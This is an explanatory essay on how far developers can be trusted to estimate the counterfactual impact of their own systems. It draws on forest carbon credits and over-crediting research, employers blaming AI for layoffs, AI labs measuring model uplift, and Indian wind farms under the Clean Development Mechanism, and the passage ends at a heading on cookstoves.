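# Can developers reliably estimate the counterfactual impact of their own systems?

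## What a counterfactual estimate is and why the estimator's position matters

A counterfactual estimate is an estimate of how much difference a system, project or product has made, compared with what would have happened without it. Governments use such estimates to judge social programmes, companies use them to sell products, and developers of artificial intelligence use them to decide whether a model is safe to release. Often the party making the estimate also built or sells the system. Such an estimate is a self-estimate, which raises the question of how far others should rely on it.

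A company that protects a tract of tropical forest can sell carbon credits to pay for the work. Each credit represents a tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air, so the number of credits depends on how much of the forest people would have cleared without the company's protection.

An employer that cuts jobs and names AI as the reason is also making a counterfactual estimate, though a cruder one. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 US job cuts between January and November 2026, or 21 per cent of all announced cuts. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas compiles the count from company announcements. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) points out that the count therefore records the reasons employers give and does not independently measure what caused each cut.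 Some of those jobs would presumably have been cut without AI.

An AI lab faces the problem when it tests whether a new model would help a novice make, say, a biological weapon. The lab wants to measure the model's uplift, which is how much better people perform with the model than with the comparison tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a framework for such tests in which developers publish scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together, with the uncertainty around each score.

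### The half that nobody observes

The counterfactual is what would have happened if the system had not existed or nobody had used it. Unlike cleared hectares, lost posts or test scores, it cannot be counted. The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation in Practice*, a handbook for evaluators of public programmes, illustrates this with a Mr Unfortunate who takes a red pill. Once he has taken it, no one can observe how he would have fared without it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name that goes back to Holland (1986), *Statistics and Causal Inference*. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) describes the limit as logical and not merely statistical. More data about Mr Unfortunate would not help, because he experiences only one of the two outcomes.

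A baseline is the estimator's figure for what would have happened without the project. In the forest case, *Demystifying voluntary carbon credits* (West et al., 2025) explains that the baseline is the deforestation the developer expects without the project, and that credits are calculated by comparing it with the deforestation that satellites or surveyors then observe. This baseline is ex ante, meaning that the estimator sets it before knowing the outcome, usually by projecting past trends. An ex post estimate is made afterwards, using what happened in similar places that had no project. It is still an estimate, but it reflects new roads, droughts or policy changes that occurred in the meantime, which a forecast made years earlier cannot.

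The people or places without the system form a control group, whose results are used to estimate the counterfactual. This works only if the two groups were similar to begin with, and often they were not. A company may protect forest so remote that nobody was about to clear it. If an evaluator compares it with forest beside a highway, the company gets credit for forest that survived because it was remote. Similarly, the workers who choose to use an AI tool may be the most enthusiastic in the office. Biases that arise because the cases that enter a programme differ from those that stay out are called selection effects. Researchers can reduce them by statistically matching protected plots with similar unprotected ones, but only to the extent that they have measured the relevant differences.

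A randomised controlled trial prevents selection bias by assigning people or sites by chance to use the system or go without it. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, and those differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of proposed standards, warns that trials can still go wrong if control-group members use a model without permission or if the model changes partway through the study. A trial also estimates an average over a group, so it cannot show what would have happened in one particular forest or at one particular firm, which is usually the subject of claims by sellers of credits or employers announcing layoffs.

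### Why small errors in the baseline matter so much

The formula itself is a subtraction:

impact = outcome with the system − outcome without it

Since nobody observes the last term, the estimator subtracts the baseline instead. An error of one hectare in the baseline therefore causes an error of one hectare in the estimated impact. Because the impact is generally much smaller than the baseline, the same error is a much larger share of the impact.

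Suppose a forest project predicts that people would clear 1,000 hectares without it, and then observes that they cleared 600. The formula gives 600 − 1,000 = −400, so the project claims to have saved 400 hectares. If the true counterfactual was 700 hectares, the project saved only 100. Its baseline was 43 per cent too high, which made its claim four times the true saving.

The less effective the project, the larger the percentage error that a wrong baseline causes in the claimed saving. The multiplier is the true counterfactual divided by the true saving, here 700 divided by 100, or 7, so a baseline that is 43 per cent too high overstates the saving by 300 per cent. Had the project held clearing down to 350 hectares, the multiplier would have been 2, and the same baseline would have overstated the saving by only 86 per cent. A baseline that is too low can also hurt a developer. With a baseline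 of 600 hectares, just 14 per cent below the truth, the original project would seem to have achieved nothing.

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared the certified claims of 44 forest projects with six independent evaluations. It found that projects had claimed, on average, 4.1 times the avoided deforestation that the evaluations supported, but that 36 of the 44 had slowed deforestation. A project can overstate a real benefit, which is part of why such claims are hard to dismiss or to accept whole.

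### Three sources of error

The most obvious source of error is that nobody knows what would have happened without the system. Even an estimator with no stake in the answer would sometimes guess too high and sometimes too low, though over many estimates these errors would probably largely cancel out. Better data and better control groups reduce this error, but auditing the developer's books doesn't, because the books don't contain the missing information.

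A different error comes from choosing among defensible baselines. A forecaster can use a five-year average or a ten-year trend, and can choose which neighbouring district to compare with the forest. Suppose three respectable methods give baselines of 650, 700 and 750 hectares for the forest above. With 600 hectares cleared, the savings are 50, 100 and 150 hectares. If the middle figure is right, a developer who always picks the highest will overstate the saving by half without reporting a false number. Something similar happened in the forest market, where early projects could choose among several approved methods. Swinfield and colleagues conclude that most of these projects used a method that gave a substantial overestimate when a more credible approved alternative was available. People running AI trials have similar freedom, since they choose the model's settings, the prompts, the handling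 of the data and the analysis. The usual remedy is to make the developer commit to a method before the results arrive, or to have someone else choose it.

In false reporting, the estimator knows one thing and writes down another. Audits and penalties are the right tools for this, because somewhere a record exists that contradicts the statement. But from outside, it can be hard to tell a false report from an honest one. Since March 2025, New York's labour department has asked employers who give notice of mass layoffs whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. According to the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year and none ticked the box. Perhaps some hid the truth. But AI may not have been behind the layoffs, and employers had little guidance on what the phrase covers, whether they had to answer, or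 whether a partial cause counts, so some could have left the box empty in good conscience.

### Who gains from which figure

Ignorance of the counterfactual does not inherently push an estimate up or down. The other two errors tend to push it in the direction that serves the estimator's interest, so it helps to know in advance which direction that is.

| Estimator | Impact estimated | Figure that pays | Why |
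|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of forest credits | Clearing avoided | High | More credits to sell |
| Employer addressing investors | Jobs lost to AI | High | Layoffs look like modernisation |
| Employer reporting to the state | Jobs lost to AI | Low | Less harm to reputation |
| AI lab assessing danger | Uplift for people planning harm | Low | Earlier release, fewer safeguards |
| AI lab promoting its product | Uplift for customers | High | More sales and investment |

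The forest seller's position is the simplest, and the verifier may share it, which makes the problem worse. Swinfield and colleagues note that certification bodies, like project developers, have a financial incentive to produce more credits.

Employers have reasons to tell different audiences different things about whether AI caused their layoffs. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics suspects that some firms "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when the real cause is something like past over-hiring, as Fortune (2026) reported in January. A month later Fortune reported a similar explanation from Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, that naming AI lets a company avoid telling investors it has struggled with tariffs, falling immigration and uncertain policy. Naming AI does not reliably lift a company's share price. Of 23 large US companies that announced AI-related layoffs,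 56 per cent then saw their shares fall, by an average of 25 per cent, according to CNBC figures in TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥* (2026). Employers have less to gain from naming AI on a state form. WIRED's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* (2026) mentions reputational risk as one reason for not doing so.

An AI lab can want a high estimate of a model's usefulness and a low estimate of the same model's danger. *Principles and Guidelines* records that the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI as uplift, while the UK AI Safety Institute uses the word for studies of how bad actors might use AI to do harm. The same ability may be both useful and dangerous. A model that corrects a chemistry student's laboratory work is a good product, but it could give the same help to someone dangerous. A lab therefore has some reason to choose demanding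 tests when it measures danger and easier ones when it measures usefulness.

### How an honest estimator can still lean one way

The best evidence on this comes from American education, where developers and independent researchers have tested the same teaching programmes. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) found that studies that a programme's developer ran or paid for gave average effects 1.7 times as large as those in independent studies of the same programme. Because the comparison is between studies of the same programme, confident developers having better products cannot explain the gap.

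Wolf told The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that there was probably some fraud but not "across the board". Developers believe in their products and want a study that shows them at their best. The outlet describes a reading study in which the researchers dropped struggling pupils who had not finished the programme but kept weak readers in the control group. It also reports that developers write their own tests, which suit what their programme teaches, and that Wolf suspects them of relabelling a failed trial as a "pilot" and filing it away. Each of these decisions may look reasonable to the person making it. Somebody who is sure that a product works will check a disappointing result for mistakes but accept a pleasing one, and so will correct only the mistakes that lower the estimate.

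Some of these gaps may have a more charitable explanation. *Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization*, a review of anti-bullying programmes, also found larger effects where the developer was involved in the evaluation, but it acknowledges that developers may simply deliver their own programmes better. In that case the effect is real, but a school that buys the programme without the developer should not expect to see it.

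The method of comparison matters as well as the estimator's interest. *Measuring impacts*, a 2025 review of healthcare evaluations, found purely positive results in 80 per cent of studies that only compared patients before and after, against 53 per cent of those with a strong counterfactual. Conflicts of interest were associated with a difference of 9 percentage points, a third of that gap. These are correlations across very different studies, so the exact ratio means little, but they suggest that a disinterested evaluator with a poor baseline is not much of a safeguard.

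### What the developer knows

The case for self-estimates is that developers have information that outsiders lack. An AI lab has usage data showing what people do with its model. It also has unreleased versions, some more capable than anything on sale, and knows its plans for them. OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), bases the company's assessment of severe risks partly on "our own internal research and signals". An outside researcher who wants to repeat a study of a closed model needs logs and technical records that the company may never share.

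Other developers have similar advantages. The people running a forest project may have heard that a logging firm was about to apply for a permit, which no satellite image would show. An employer may even have something close to a direct record of the counterfactual. If it cut 1,000 jobs, and a staffing plan from before anyone considered the AI software already listed 900 of them, its managers have good reason to attribute only about 100 of the cuts to AI. An economist who has only the announcement of the cuts cannot make that correction or tell whether the managers did.

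## Forest carbon credits and predicted deforestation

Forest projects offer an unusually good test of whether developers' local knowledge makes up for their incentive to predict high deforestation. Developers recorded their forecasts, and satellites kept photographing the forests and the land around them, so outsiders can later check those forecasts against the images. The projects are called REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. Most of the research covers projects registered with Verra, a private American organisation that sets rules for carbon credits and issues them.

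### From forecast to credit

A developer begins by studying who clears forest in the area and why. The developer cannot measure a rate of clearing on the project's own land, because Verra requires it to be entirely forested on the start date. The developer therefore picks a reference region, at least as large as the project, and measures how quickly people cleared the forest there over a past period, often ten years. The developer then uses that rate to predict future clearing and estimates how much of it would fall inside the project. This estimate is the baseline, which an auditor checks before Verra registers the project.

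Once the project is running, the developer measures how much forest people clear, subtracts this from the baseline and converts the difference into tonnes of carbon dioxide. An auditor paid by the developer reviews the result. Verra then issues the credits for the developer to sell.

Suppose a project covers 100,000 hectares of forest and its reference region loses 1 per cent of its forest a year. If the developer applies that rate to the project, the baseline is a loss of 1,000 hectares a year. If people then clear only 200 hectares in a year, the project is credited with saving 800. At 250 tonnes of carbon dioxide a hectare, it earns 200,000 credits. If the reference region had lost 2 per cent a year, the project would have earned 450,000 credits with the same amount of clearing.

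The developer must also estimate and deduct leakage, another counterfactual quantity, which is clearing that the project pushes somewhere else. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 75 projects that deducted, on average, 2.6 per cent for people moving their activities and 4.4 per cent for market effects. It contrasts this with a study of the forest sector that put average leakage at 39.6 per cent, though its estimates ranged from below zero to 100 per cent. In the example above, the choice between those averages changes the number of credits by about 65,000 a year.

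Verra describes its system as ex post crediting because it issues credits only after a project has reported its results. The forest clearing is observed after the fact, but the developer subtracts it from a baseline that is still an ex ante forecast.

### The developer's choices

Most existing projects used one of four methods that Verra had approved. The developer chose the method and made several further choices in applying it.

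The reference region is the most obviously important factor. Verra's methods generally required it to resemble the project in features such as slope, forest type and the causes of clearing. Two methods allowed a margin of 10 per cent, another allowed 20 per cent, and VM0009 set no margin. Swinfield and colleagues were able to map the reference regions of 17 projects. One reference region in Peru was right beside its project, yet the average journey to a town with a healthcare facility took 13.8 hours from the region and 25.5 hours from the project. Easier access raises the baseline. The region was also 78 per cent forested at the start, compared with 95 per cent for the project.

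A developer could forecast deforestation by averaging past clearing or by fitting a trend to it, and a rising trend gives a higher baseline than an average of the same years. VM0009 used a logistic curve, which climbs more and more steeply before it levels off. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024) show in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* that this curve could inflate the baseline in a project's early years, and that the method's way of counting time could add an artificial jump in the first year.

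Two of the four methods also required a risk map. Software ranks every patch of the reference region by how likely people are to clear it, based on factors such as distance to roads, and assigns the predicted clearing to the riskiest patches first. Only predicted clearing inside the project counts towards its baseline. Developers could choose among many algorithms, and a map that put more of the clearing inside the project was worth more money. The methods required the map to be checked against real clearing, but this check seems to have ruled out few maps. West, Alford-Jones and colleagues report that in an examination of nine projects, the best map scored 11.7 per cent on a scale where 100 is a perfect match, and three scored under 1 per cent.

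West, Bomfim and Haya used the approved methods to build seven alternative baselines for each of four real projects, to measure the combined effect of these choices. The table gives total predicted clearing in hectares, from the start of each project to a year between 2017 and 2020.

| Project | Lowest alternative | Highest alternative | Developer's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil (no. 1112) | 363 | 8,713 | 4,547 |
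| Colombia (no. 1396) | 931 | 3,166 | 8,735 |
| DR Congo (no. 934) | 11,271 | 60,512 | 66,896 |
| Peru (no. 944) | 3,092 | 77,943 | 26,528 |

On average, the highest alternative was more than 14 times the lowest. Of the 28 alternatives, 23 were below the developer's own figure. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used different forest maps from the developers and had to infer the Congolese baseline from the reported emissions. The developers in Brazil and Peru also could have claimed far more than they did. But an auditor can check very little when the method allows both 3,092 and 77,943 hectares for the same forest.

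### Rebuilding the counterfactual afterwards

Independent evaluators make their estimates afterwards, using similar forest that had no project, so a change in government policy affects both sides of the comparison. This matters in Brazil. Mongabay's *REDD carbon and deforestation cuts in Amazon overestimated* (2020) explains that the government there had separately reduced forest loss and that project baselines had not properly allowed for it. The projects were in effect taking credit for part of the government's reduction.

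One way to find comparable forest is matching, in which the evaluator divides the project into small plots, often the 30-metre squares of a satellite image, and looks for a similar plot elsewhere for each one. Swinfield and colleagues considered only plots in the same country and type of ecosystem that had the same forest status as the project plot at the start of the project and five and ten years earlier. They excluded plots within 5 kilometres of any REDD+ project, where leakage might have increased clearing. From the remaining plots, they chose the closest match on slope, elevation, travel time and the amount of cleared land nearby. They repeated the process 100 times with different samples and discarded any set in which the project plots and their matches still differed noticeably on any of these measures.

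The alternative is a synthetic control, a weighted blend of a few whole sites. Say a project area lost 150 hectares a year before the project began, while untreated site A lost 100 and untreated site B lost 300. A blend of three-quarters A and one-quarter B also lost 150. If A then loses 120 hectares a year and B loses 400, the blend loses 190, and that becomes the baseline. If the project area loses 130, the project has saved an estimated 60 hectares a year. In practice, a computer chooses the weights so that the blend fits the project area's whole history of clearing and other characteristics of its land. The method assumes that the blend continues to lose forest at the rate the project area would have without the project, which nobody can check directly.

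### How much clearing the projects prevented

*Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (West, Börner and colleagues, 2020) applied synthetic controls to 12 projects, building each control from two to nine rural properties. By Verra's count, the study found less forest loss than in the controls at only four of the 12. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (West and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to 26 project sites in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. Most had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. The results supported 6.1 per cent of the credits. The Guardian, working from both studies while the later one was still a preprint, reported that about 94 per cent of the credits should not have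 been approved.

Matching produced more favourable results. Guizar-Coutiño, Coomes and colleagues (2022) examined 40 projects in nine countries and found that 34 had less deforestation than their matched plots. Overall, the projects had cut deforestation by 47 per cent in their first five years.

These findings are compatible, because a project can slow clearing and still claim far too many credits. Verra stressed the apparent contradiction, but the 2022 study tested only whether projects had slowed clearing. It did not compare the savings with the credits.

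The synthesis by Swinfield and colleagues, published as a preprint in November 2025 and in *Nature Communications* in 2026, addresses both questions together. Its six evaluations include the three above. Projects were over-credited by 4.1 times on average, but their combined claims were 10.7 times the avoided deforestation that the evaluations supported. The total is worse than the average because a few very large projects overclaimed the most. Without the nine biggest issuers, the combined ratio falls to about 4. The average also somewhat understates over-crediting because it leaves out projects that appeared to have saved no forest, for which no sensible ratio exists. Both figures are uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals of 2.7 to 7.0 for the average and 5.4 to 26.5 for the total. Three projects, two of them in Madagascar, had saved more forest than they claimed.

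### The case against the evaluations

In a 2023 review responding to the Guardian, Verra called the two synthetic-control studies "patently unreliable". It objected that West and colleagues had ignored social and economic causes of deforestation, used too few control sites, and picked sites that faced no serious threat. It rated the matching study moderately reliable.

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) examined the 2023 study in more detail in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. Several of them work for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one sits on a Verra advisory group, but their criticisms are specific enough to test.

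Some of the criticisms concern arithmetic. The 2023 study divided the savings it found by the 89 million credits that projects expected to earn, rather than the 65 million they had issued. The critics argue that it also converted hectares into tonnes incorrectly. Fixing both errors raises the share of credits supported by those savings from 6.1 to 9.8 per cent, which Mitchard and colleagues concede is still far below 100 per cent.

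Their complaint about control sites is more serious. The Congolese project in the table above protects dense rainforest, but three of its four control sites were in savanna woodland and the other was more than 600 kilometres away. The whole project area was in a logging concession that the project was set up to keep inactive, but none of the control sites were in a concession. The developer's official reference region was hardly better. West, Bomfim and Haya note that it was about 650 kilometres from the project and apparently more heavily populated and closer to major markets.

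Mitchard and colleagues also found that the 2023 study's results were unstable. When they removed one filter the study used to choose control sites, seven project areas switched from having less clearing than their controls to having more, or the reverse. The estimate for one Colombian project changed from 7,000 hectares saved to 2,500 hectares lost. They also tested whether each synthetic control had tracked its project before the project began, and 24 of 30 failed at least one of two standard checks.

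Evaluations disagree about individual projects. Of the 12 Brazilian projects, the 2020 study found benefits at four, while the matching study found less deforestation at 11. Verra counted ten projects that appeared in both the 2023 study and the matching study, and judged that the two studies' findings fully agreed on only three. A single evaluation may therefore be an unreliable guide to whether a particular project worked.

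Over-crediting is easier to establish than a reduction in deforestation. Among the 42 projects with more than one independent estimate, Swinfield and colleagues could be statistically confident that 12 had reduced deforestation and that 32 had claimed too much. Estimates for the same project often differ on whether it saved a little forest or none, but the developer's claim is usually far above all of them. The confidence intervals reflect only the differences between evaluations, so they do not account for any error common to all of them. The six evaluations also overlap in data and methods, and West and Guizar-Coutiño helped write Swinfield's synthesis. Still, three of the evaluations used matching and three used synthetic controls, so a flaw found only in the 2023 study cannot explain the result.

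A shared error could come from poor forest maps. If a map misses clearing in both places, the difference between them shrinks. Mitchard and colleagues express this with a formula:

measured saving = true saving × (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of real clearing that the map picks up, and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact forest that it wrongly marks as cleared. The makers of the global map used in the 2023 study report rates of 0.83 and 0.002 for wet tropical forest. At those rates, the study would have understated savings by about 17 per cent, which is far too little to explain a fourfold gap. In the drier woodlands of southern and eastern Africa, one field study implies rates of 0.19 and 0.08. There the map would miss 89 per cent of the true saving, so a project that prevented all clearing would appear to have failed.

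Swinfield and colleagues tested the objection by comparing maps of the forest inside 36 projects. A European Union map that the matching studies use showed more clearing than the developers' own maps, with a median loss of 0.26 per cent of the forest a year compared with 0.17 per cent. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted only long-term losses and included degraded forest. They couldn't repeat the test in the reference regions, because developers had not reported clearing there. The European map also covers only humid forest and is not the one Mitchard and colleagues criticised. So the objection fails for rainforest projects, which make up most of the evidence, but it remains a good reason to doubt the findings on Tanzania and Zambia. Verra has had the same difficulty with its own maps of East African dry forest, where sparse trees are hard to see from space.

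Evaluators could also have missed a feature that put project forests in greater danger than the forests they were matched with. Guizar-Coutiño and others, cited by Swinfield and colleagues, calculated that such a feature would need several times the influence of the strongest factor they had measured to change their findings. That seems unlikely across dozens of projects, but it is quite possible for any one of them, such as a forest with a dormant logging concession.

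### Where the excess came from

For 17 projects, Swinfield and colleagues had enough data to identify the sources of the overclaim. The developers claimed to have prevented the loss of 0.95 per cent of the forest a year, while the independent estimate, based on matching, was 0.18 per cent. The researchers replaced one component of the independent estimate at a time with the developers' version and measured how the estimate changed.

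Using the developers' measurements of clearing inside the projects barely changed the figure, which became 0.20 per cent. Using their reference regions raised it to 0.64 per cent, an increase equal to 57 per cent of the gap. The developers' maps appeared to detect less clearing than the public map, and correcting the reference regions for this lowered the figure to 0.35 per cent. The researchers attribute the remaining rise from 0.35 to 0.95 per cent, which equals 78 per cent of the gap, to the forecasting models.

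That last share is what was left over, and it depends on the assumption that the developers' maps missed as much clearing in the reference regions as in the projects. Most of the individual steps were also not statistically significant, with only 17 projects in the sample. The split between regions and models is therefore rough. It is more certain that the baseline is the problem, because replacing the measurements of what happened inside the projects made almost no difference.

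Developers are probably also drawn to low-risk forest when they choose sites. West, Alford-Jones and colleagues describe this as adverse selection, in which the developer knows more than the certifier about how threatened a forest is, and can earn credits from a baseline that predicts heavy deforestation in a place where few people wanted the land. Local knowledge that should make developers' estimates of their own impact more accurate can therefore help them find sites where they can exaggerate it.

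The Suruí project in Brazil drew on indigenous residents' knowledge and tested its forecasting model properly. It was the only one of the 12 Brazilian projects in the 2020 study whose baseline trend matched the synthetic control. This made its impact estimate credible, but the project later collapsed as illegal miners and cattle ranchers moved in.

### Taking the baseline away from the developer

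In November 2023 Verra released a new method, VM0048, under which developers no longer set the overall forecast. Mapping firms that Verra selects measure past deforestation across a whole jurisdiction, such as a Brazilian state, and use the average as the forecast. They then allocate the predicted clearing across the jurisdiction using a risk map. If the forecast for a state is 10,000 hectares a year and a project's land carries 3 per cent of the risk, its baseline is 300 hectares a year. A project's share can increase only if the share allocated to other land in the state falls. Baselines also expire after six years instead of ten.

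The change came slowly. The first two final maps, for the Brazilian states of Pará and Mato Grosso, came out in June 2025, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra operationalises flagship REDD+ methodology in first two jurisdictions* (2025). Verra's *REDD projects in many major geographies now able to move ahead* puts the total at nine jurisdictions: Peru, five Brazilian states, Colombia, Cambodia and one Congolese province. Space Intelligence, which employs several of the 2023 critics, is one of the firms Verra chose to make the next maps, according to decarbonfuse's *Verra Selects Data Service Providers to Produce REDD Risk Maps* (2026).

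*VM0048 after two years* (2026), by the carbon credit rating firm Calyx Global, offers the best early evidence. As of mid-April 2026, Verra had not issued any credits under the method, though it was close to issuing the first. Calyx applied the new maps to 15 established Brazilian projects and found that they would earn about 40 per cent fewer credits on average. Almost half of the projects would lose 50 per cent or more, and a few would gain slightly.

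A cut of that size is progress but may not be enough. If a typical project claims 4.1 times what it should, a 40 per cent cut still leaves it claiming about 2.5 times. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of projects, and the total could improve more if the deepest cuts fall on the projects that overclaim most. Calyx also reports that the new maps agree closely with its own risk assessments. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use many of the same variables, including distance to roads and past clearing. Nobody has yet compared credits under VM0048 with an ex post evaluation.

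All 97 existing projects of this type must switch to VM0048 at their first verification after the final map for their jurisdiction has been out for six months. Calyx found that a number of them had applied early enough to use their old baselines one more time. Three of the five Peruvian projects seeking verification will use the new map, but probably none of the four in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia will. The first credits under VM0048 may therefore come from projects that stand to lose less from it, which would make the method's effect look smaller than it is.

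Developers still choose the figure for how much carbon a hectare holds, and they also measure the clearing on their own land. The forecast is still an average of past deforestation, taken over ten years according to Calyx and five or six according to Swinfield and colleagues. Where deforestation is already falling, projects will therefore receive credit for a decline that would have happened anyway. Swinfield and colleagues report that in jurisdictions without such a scheme, actual deforestation has differed from this kind of forecast by as much as 100 per cent. These errors would roughly balance if jurisdictions joined at random, but governments that expect deforestation to fall have more reason to join.

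Swinfield and colleagues want certifiers to use the evaluators' method and issue credits only against matched forest measured over the same years. Verra already accepts such comparisons for some projects that improve the management of working forests. Developers would not wait longer for credits, because they already have to measure the clearing before they can claim any. But they would have to invest without knowing their baseline, and a project that protected its forest could still earn little if people lost interest in clearing the land around it. Buyers could spread that risk across several projects, but they would have to pay more per credit because there would be far fewer to sell.

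## Carbon credits for wind farms and cookstoves

A forest developer has to predict how much land people would have cleared, but the counterfactual for a wind farm is closer to all or nothing. If the developer would have built the wind farm without carbon credits, the credits represent no cut in emissions, however much clean electricity the turbines produce. A developer who earns credits this way is a free rider. A cut in emissions is additional only if it would not have happened without the credits.

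The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which governments created under the UN's Kyoto Protocol of 1997, was the biggest attempt to tell free riders, which would have gone ahead anyway, from projects that needed the credits. It let rich countries meet part of their emissions targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. A credit for a free rider does more harm than a wasted subsidy, because the buyer uses it to emit another tonne.

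### How developers showed that they needed the money

*Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) describes investment analysis, which was the main test for renewable energy projects. The developer calculates the project's internal rate of return, roughly the yearly percentage it earns on the money invested, with and without income from credits. The project passes if the credits raise its return from below a benchmark to above it.

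Developers could also use barrier analysis, arguing that something other than low profit stood in the way, such as a lack of trained staff or banks that would not lend for an unfamiliar technology. Such claims are hard to disprove, because almost every large project meets obstacles, including those that go ahead without help. As a cross-check, the common practice test required developers to explain why their project was different if similar ones were already widespread without credits. But developers left other CDM projects out when counting similar projects, so a technology could spread quickly and still look rare. In India, CDM projects made up nearly half of the wind capacity added between 2000 and 2013.

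The host country's government reviewed each application first, then an accredited auditor, and then the CDM's Executive Board. All three depended on the developer's account of its own finances. Calel and colleagues report that applications often relied on subjective arguments or left out the data behind their calculations, and that the authorities could not verify the results even when the data were included. For example, the price of a turbine may be in a private contract, and future wind speeds and repair costs can only be forecast.

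Small changes in those forecasts can decide the result. Suppose a wind farm costs 100 million rupees and will earn 14 million a year, after running costs, for 20 years. Its return of 12.7 per cent is above the benchmark of 12 per cent, so it should fail the test. If the developer lowers its earnings forecast by 7 per cent, to 13 million a year, the return drops to 11.5 per cent. Credits worth 0.6 million a year then raise it to 12.3 per cent, and the project passes. The developer would presumably still show its bank the higher forecast.

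Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) note in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* that income from credits was often small compared with income from selling electricity, and that credit prices could swing widely. A bank deciding whether to lend to a large wind farm would probably give such income little weight, which is a more basic reason to doubt that credits decided many of these investments.

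Auditors could have rejected the weakest applications, but did not always do so. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025) cites an analysis of Joint Implementation, a sister programme in which host countries chose and paid the auditing firms. One firm audited the projects behind 78 per cent of the credits. In a random sample, 77 per cent of the projects it approved made implausible claims of additionality, compared with 12 per cent of those approved by other auditors. The firms may have audited different kinds of project, but such a large gap suggests a stricter auditor could have caught many of the bad claims from the documents alone.

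### Why a fairly good test can approve mostly free riders

Suppose 100 developers apply for credits and only 20 of them need the money. The test passes all 20, but it also passes 30 per cent of the other 80, which is 24 projects. The regulator therefore approves 44 projects, and 24 of them, or 55 per cent, are free riders, even though the test rejects 56 of the 80 applicants who do not need the money.

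The share of free riders among approved projects depends as much on the mix of applicants as on the test. If 80 of the 100 applicants had needed the money, the test would have approved only 6 free riders at the same error rate, or 7 per cent of the 86 approved projects.

Free riders have more reason to apply than developers who need the credits. Suppose the credits are worth 10 million rupees to a project and applying costs 2 million. A developer who would build anyway gains 8 million by applying. A developer whose project is 9 million short of being worth building would still be 1 million short after receiving the credits and paying for the application, and so doesn't apply. The same adverse selection brings low-risk forests into forest schemes.

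A stricter test helps only if it can distinguish free riders from developers who need the money. Suppose the regulator demands a wider gap between the project's return and the benchmark, which halves the share of free riders who pass to 15 per cent but also excludes 8 of the 20 developers who need the money. The regulator would then approve 12 free riders and 12 developers who need the money, so half of the approved projects would still be free riders.

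### Indian wind farms that needed no help

An outsider cannot redo the investment analysis without the developer's private figures, so Calel and colleagues compared wind farms with one another instead. If someone built a small wind farm in a poor location without credits, they must have expected it to be profitable. A larger farm in a better location, built in the same state and year, should have been even more profitable, so its developer did not need credits either.

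The study classed a CDM wind farm as an obvious free rider if at least one farm built without credits in the same state and year was no larger, no windier and no closer to a grid connection. Larger farms spread their planning costs over more turbines, windier sites produce more power, and shorter connections cost less to build and waste less electricity. Farms built in the same state and year also received the same regulated electricity price and faced similar taxes.

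One CDM wind farm, at Jangi in Gujarat, had a capacity of 91.8 megawatts. Ten miles away at Surajbari, another developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm in the same year without credits. The Surajbari site offered about 5 per cent less power per megawatt of capacity and was 3 miles further from the nearest substation. If Surajbari was worth building without credits, Jangi almost certainly was too.

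The researchers applied this comparison to 1,346 Indian wind farms built between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 had registered with the CDM. They found that 257 of the 476 (54 per cent) were obvious free riders, which received 52 per cent of the credits. The real share is probably higher, because the method detects a free rider only if a clearly inferior wind farm nearby was built without credits.

Calel and colleagues then simulated a lottery that handed out the same number of registrations each year at random. In about two of every three draws, the lottery chose fewer obvious free riders than the CDM had, and in 996 of 1,000 draws it gave such projects fewer credits. The researchers attribute the CDM's worse results mainly to the institutions involved. Indian officials wanted projects that would contribute most to the country's development goals, which often meant big farms in good locations,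 and the Executive Board had limited resources and limited political freedom to reject the projects governments sent it.

The small farms may have had advantages that do not appear in the data, such as cheap loans or a developer with unusual experience. To check for this, the researchers repeated the comparison within single villages, among farms with the same make of turbine and among similar types of developer, and the result held. They also looked at about 200 approved applications that they could not match to any completed farm. If developers had abandoned these projects because they were unprofitable even with credits, few should look like obvious free riders, and only 6.8 per cent did. This supports the method, though some of the unmatched projects may have been built in a form too different from the application to recognise.

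In theory, the remaining CDM farms could have made up for the free riders by encouraging other developers to build. But they would have had to save 2.12 tonnes for every credit they received, which would mean they had caused half of all the wind capacity India built outside the CDM. Calel and colleagues found little evidence of such spillovers. They had chosen India partly because the CDM should have worked well there. The country had almost no wind power in 2000, and the main obstacle seemed to be the high initial cost of wind farms.

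### How much wood a cookstove saves

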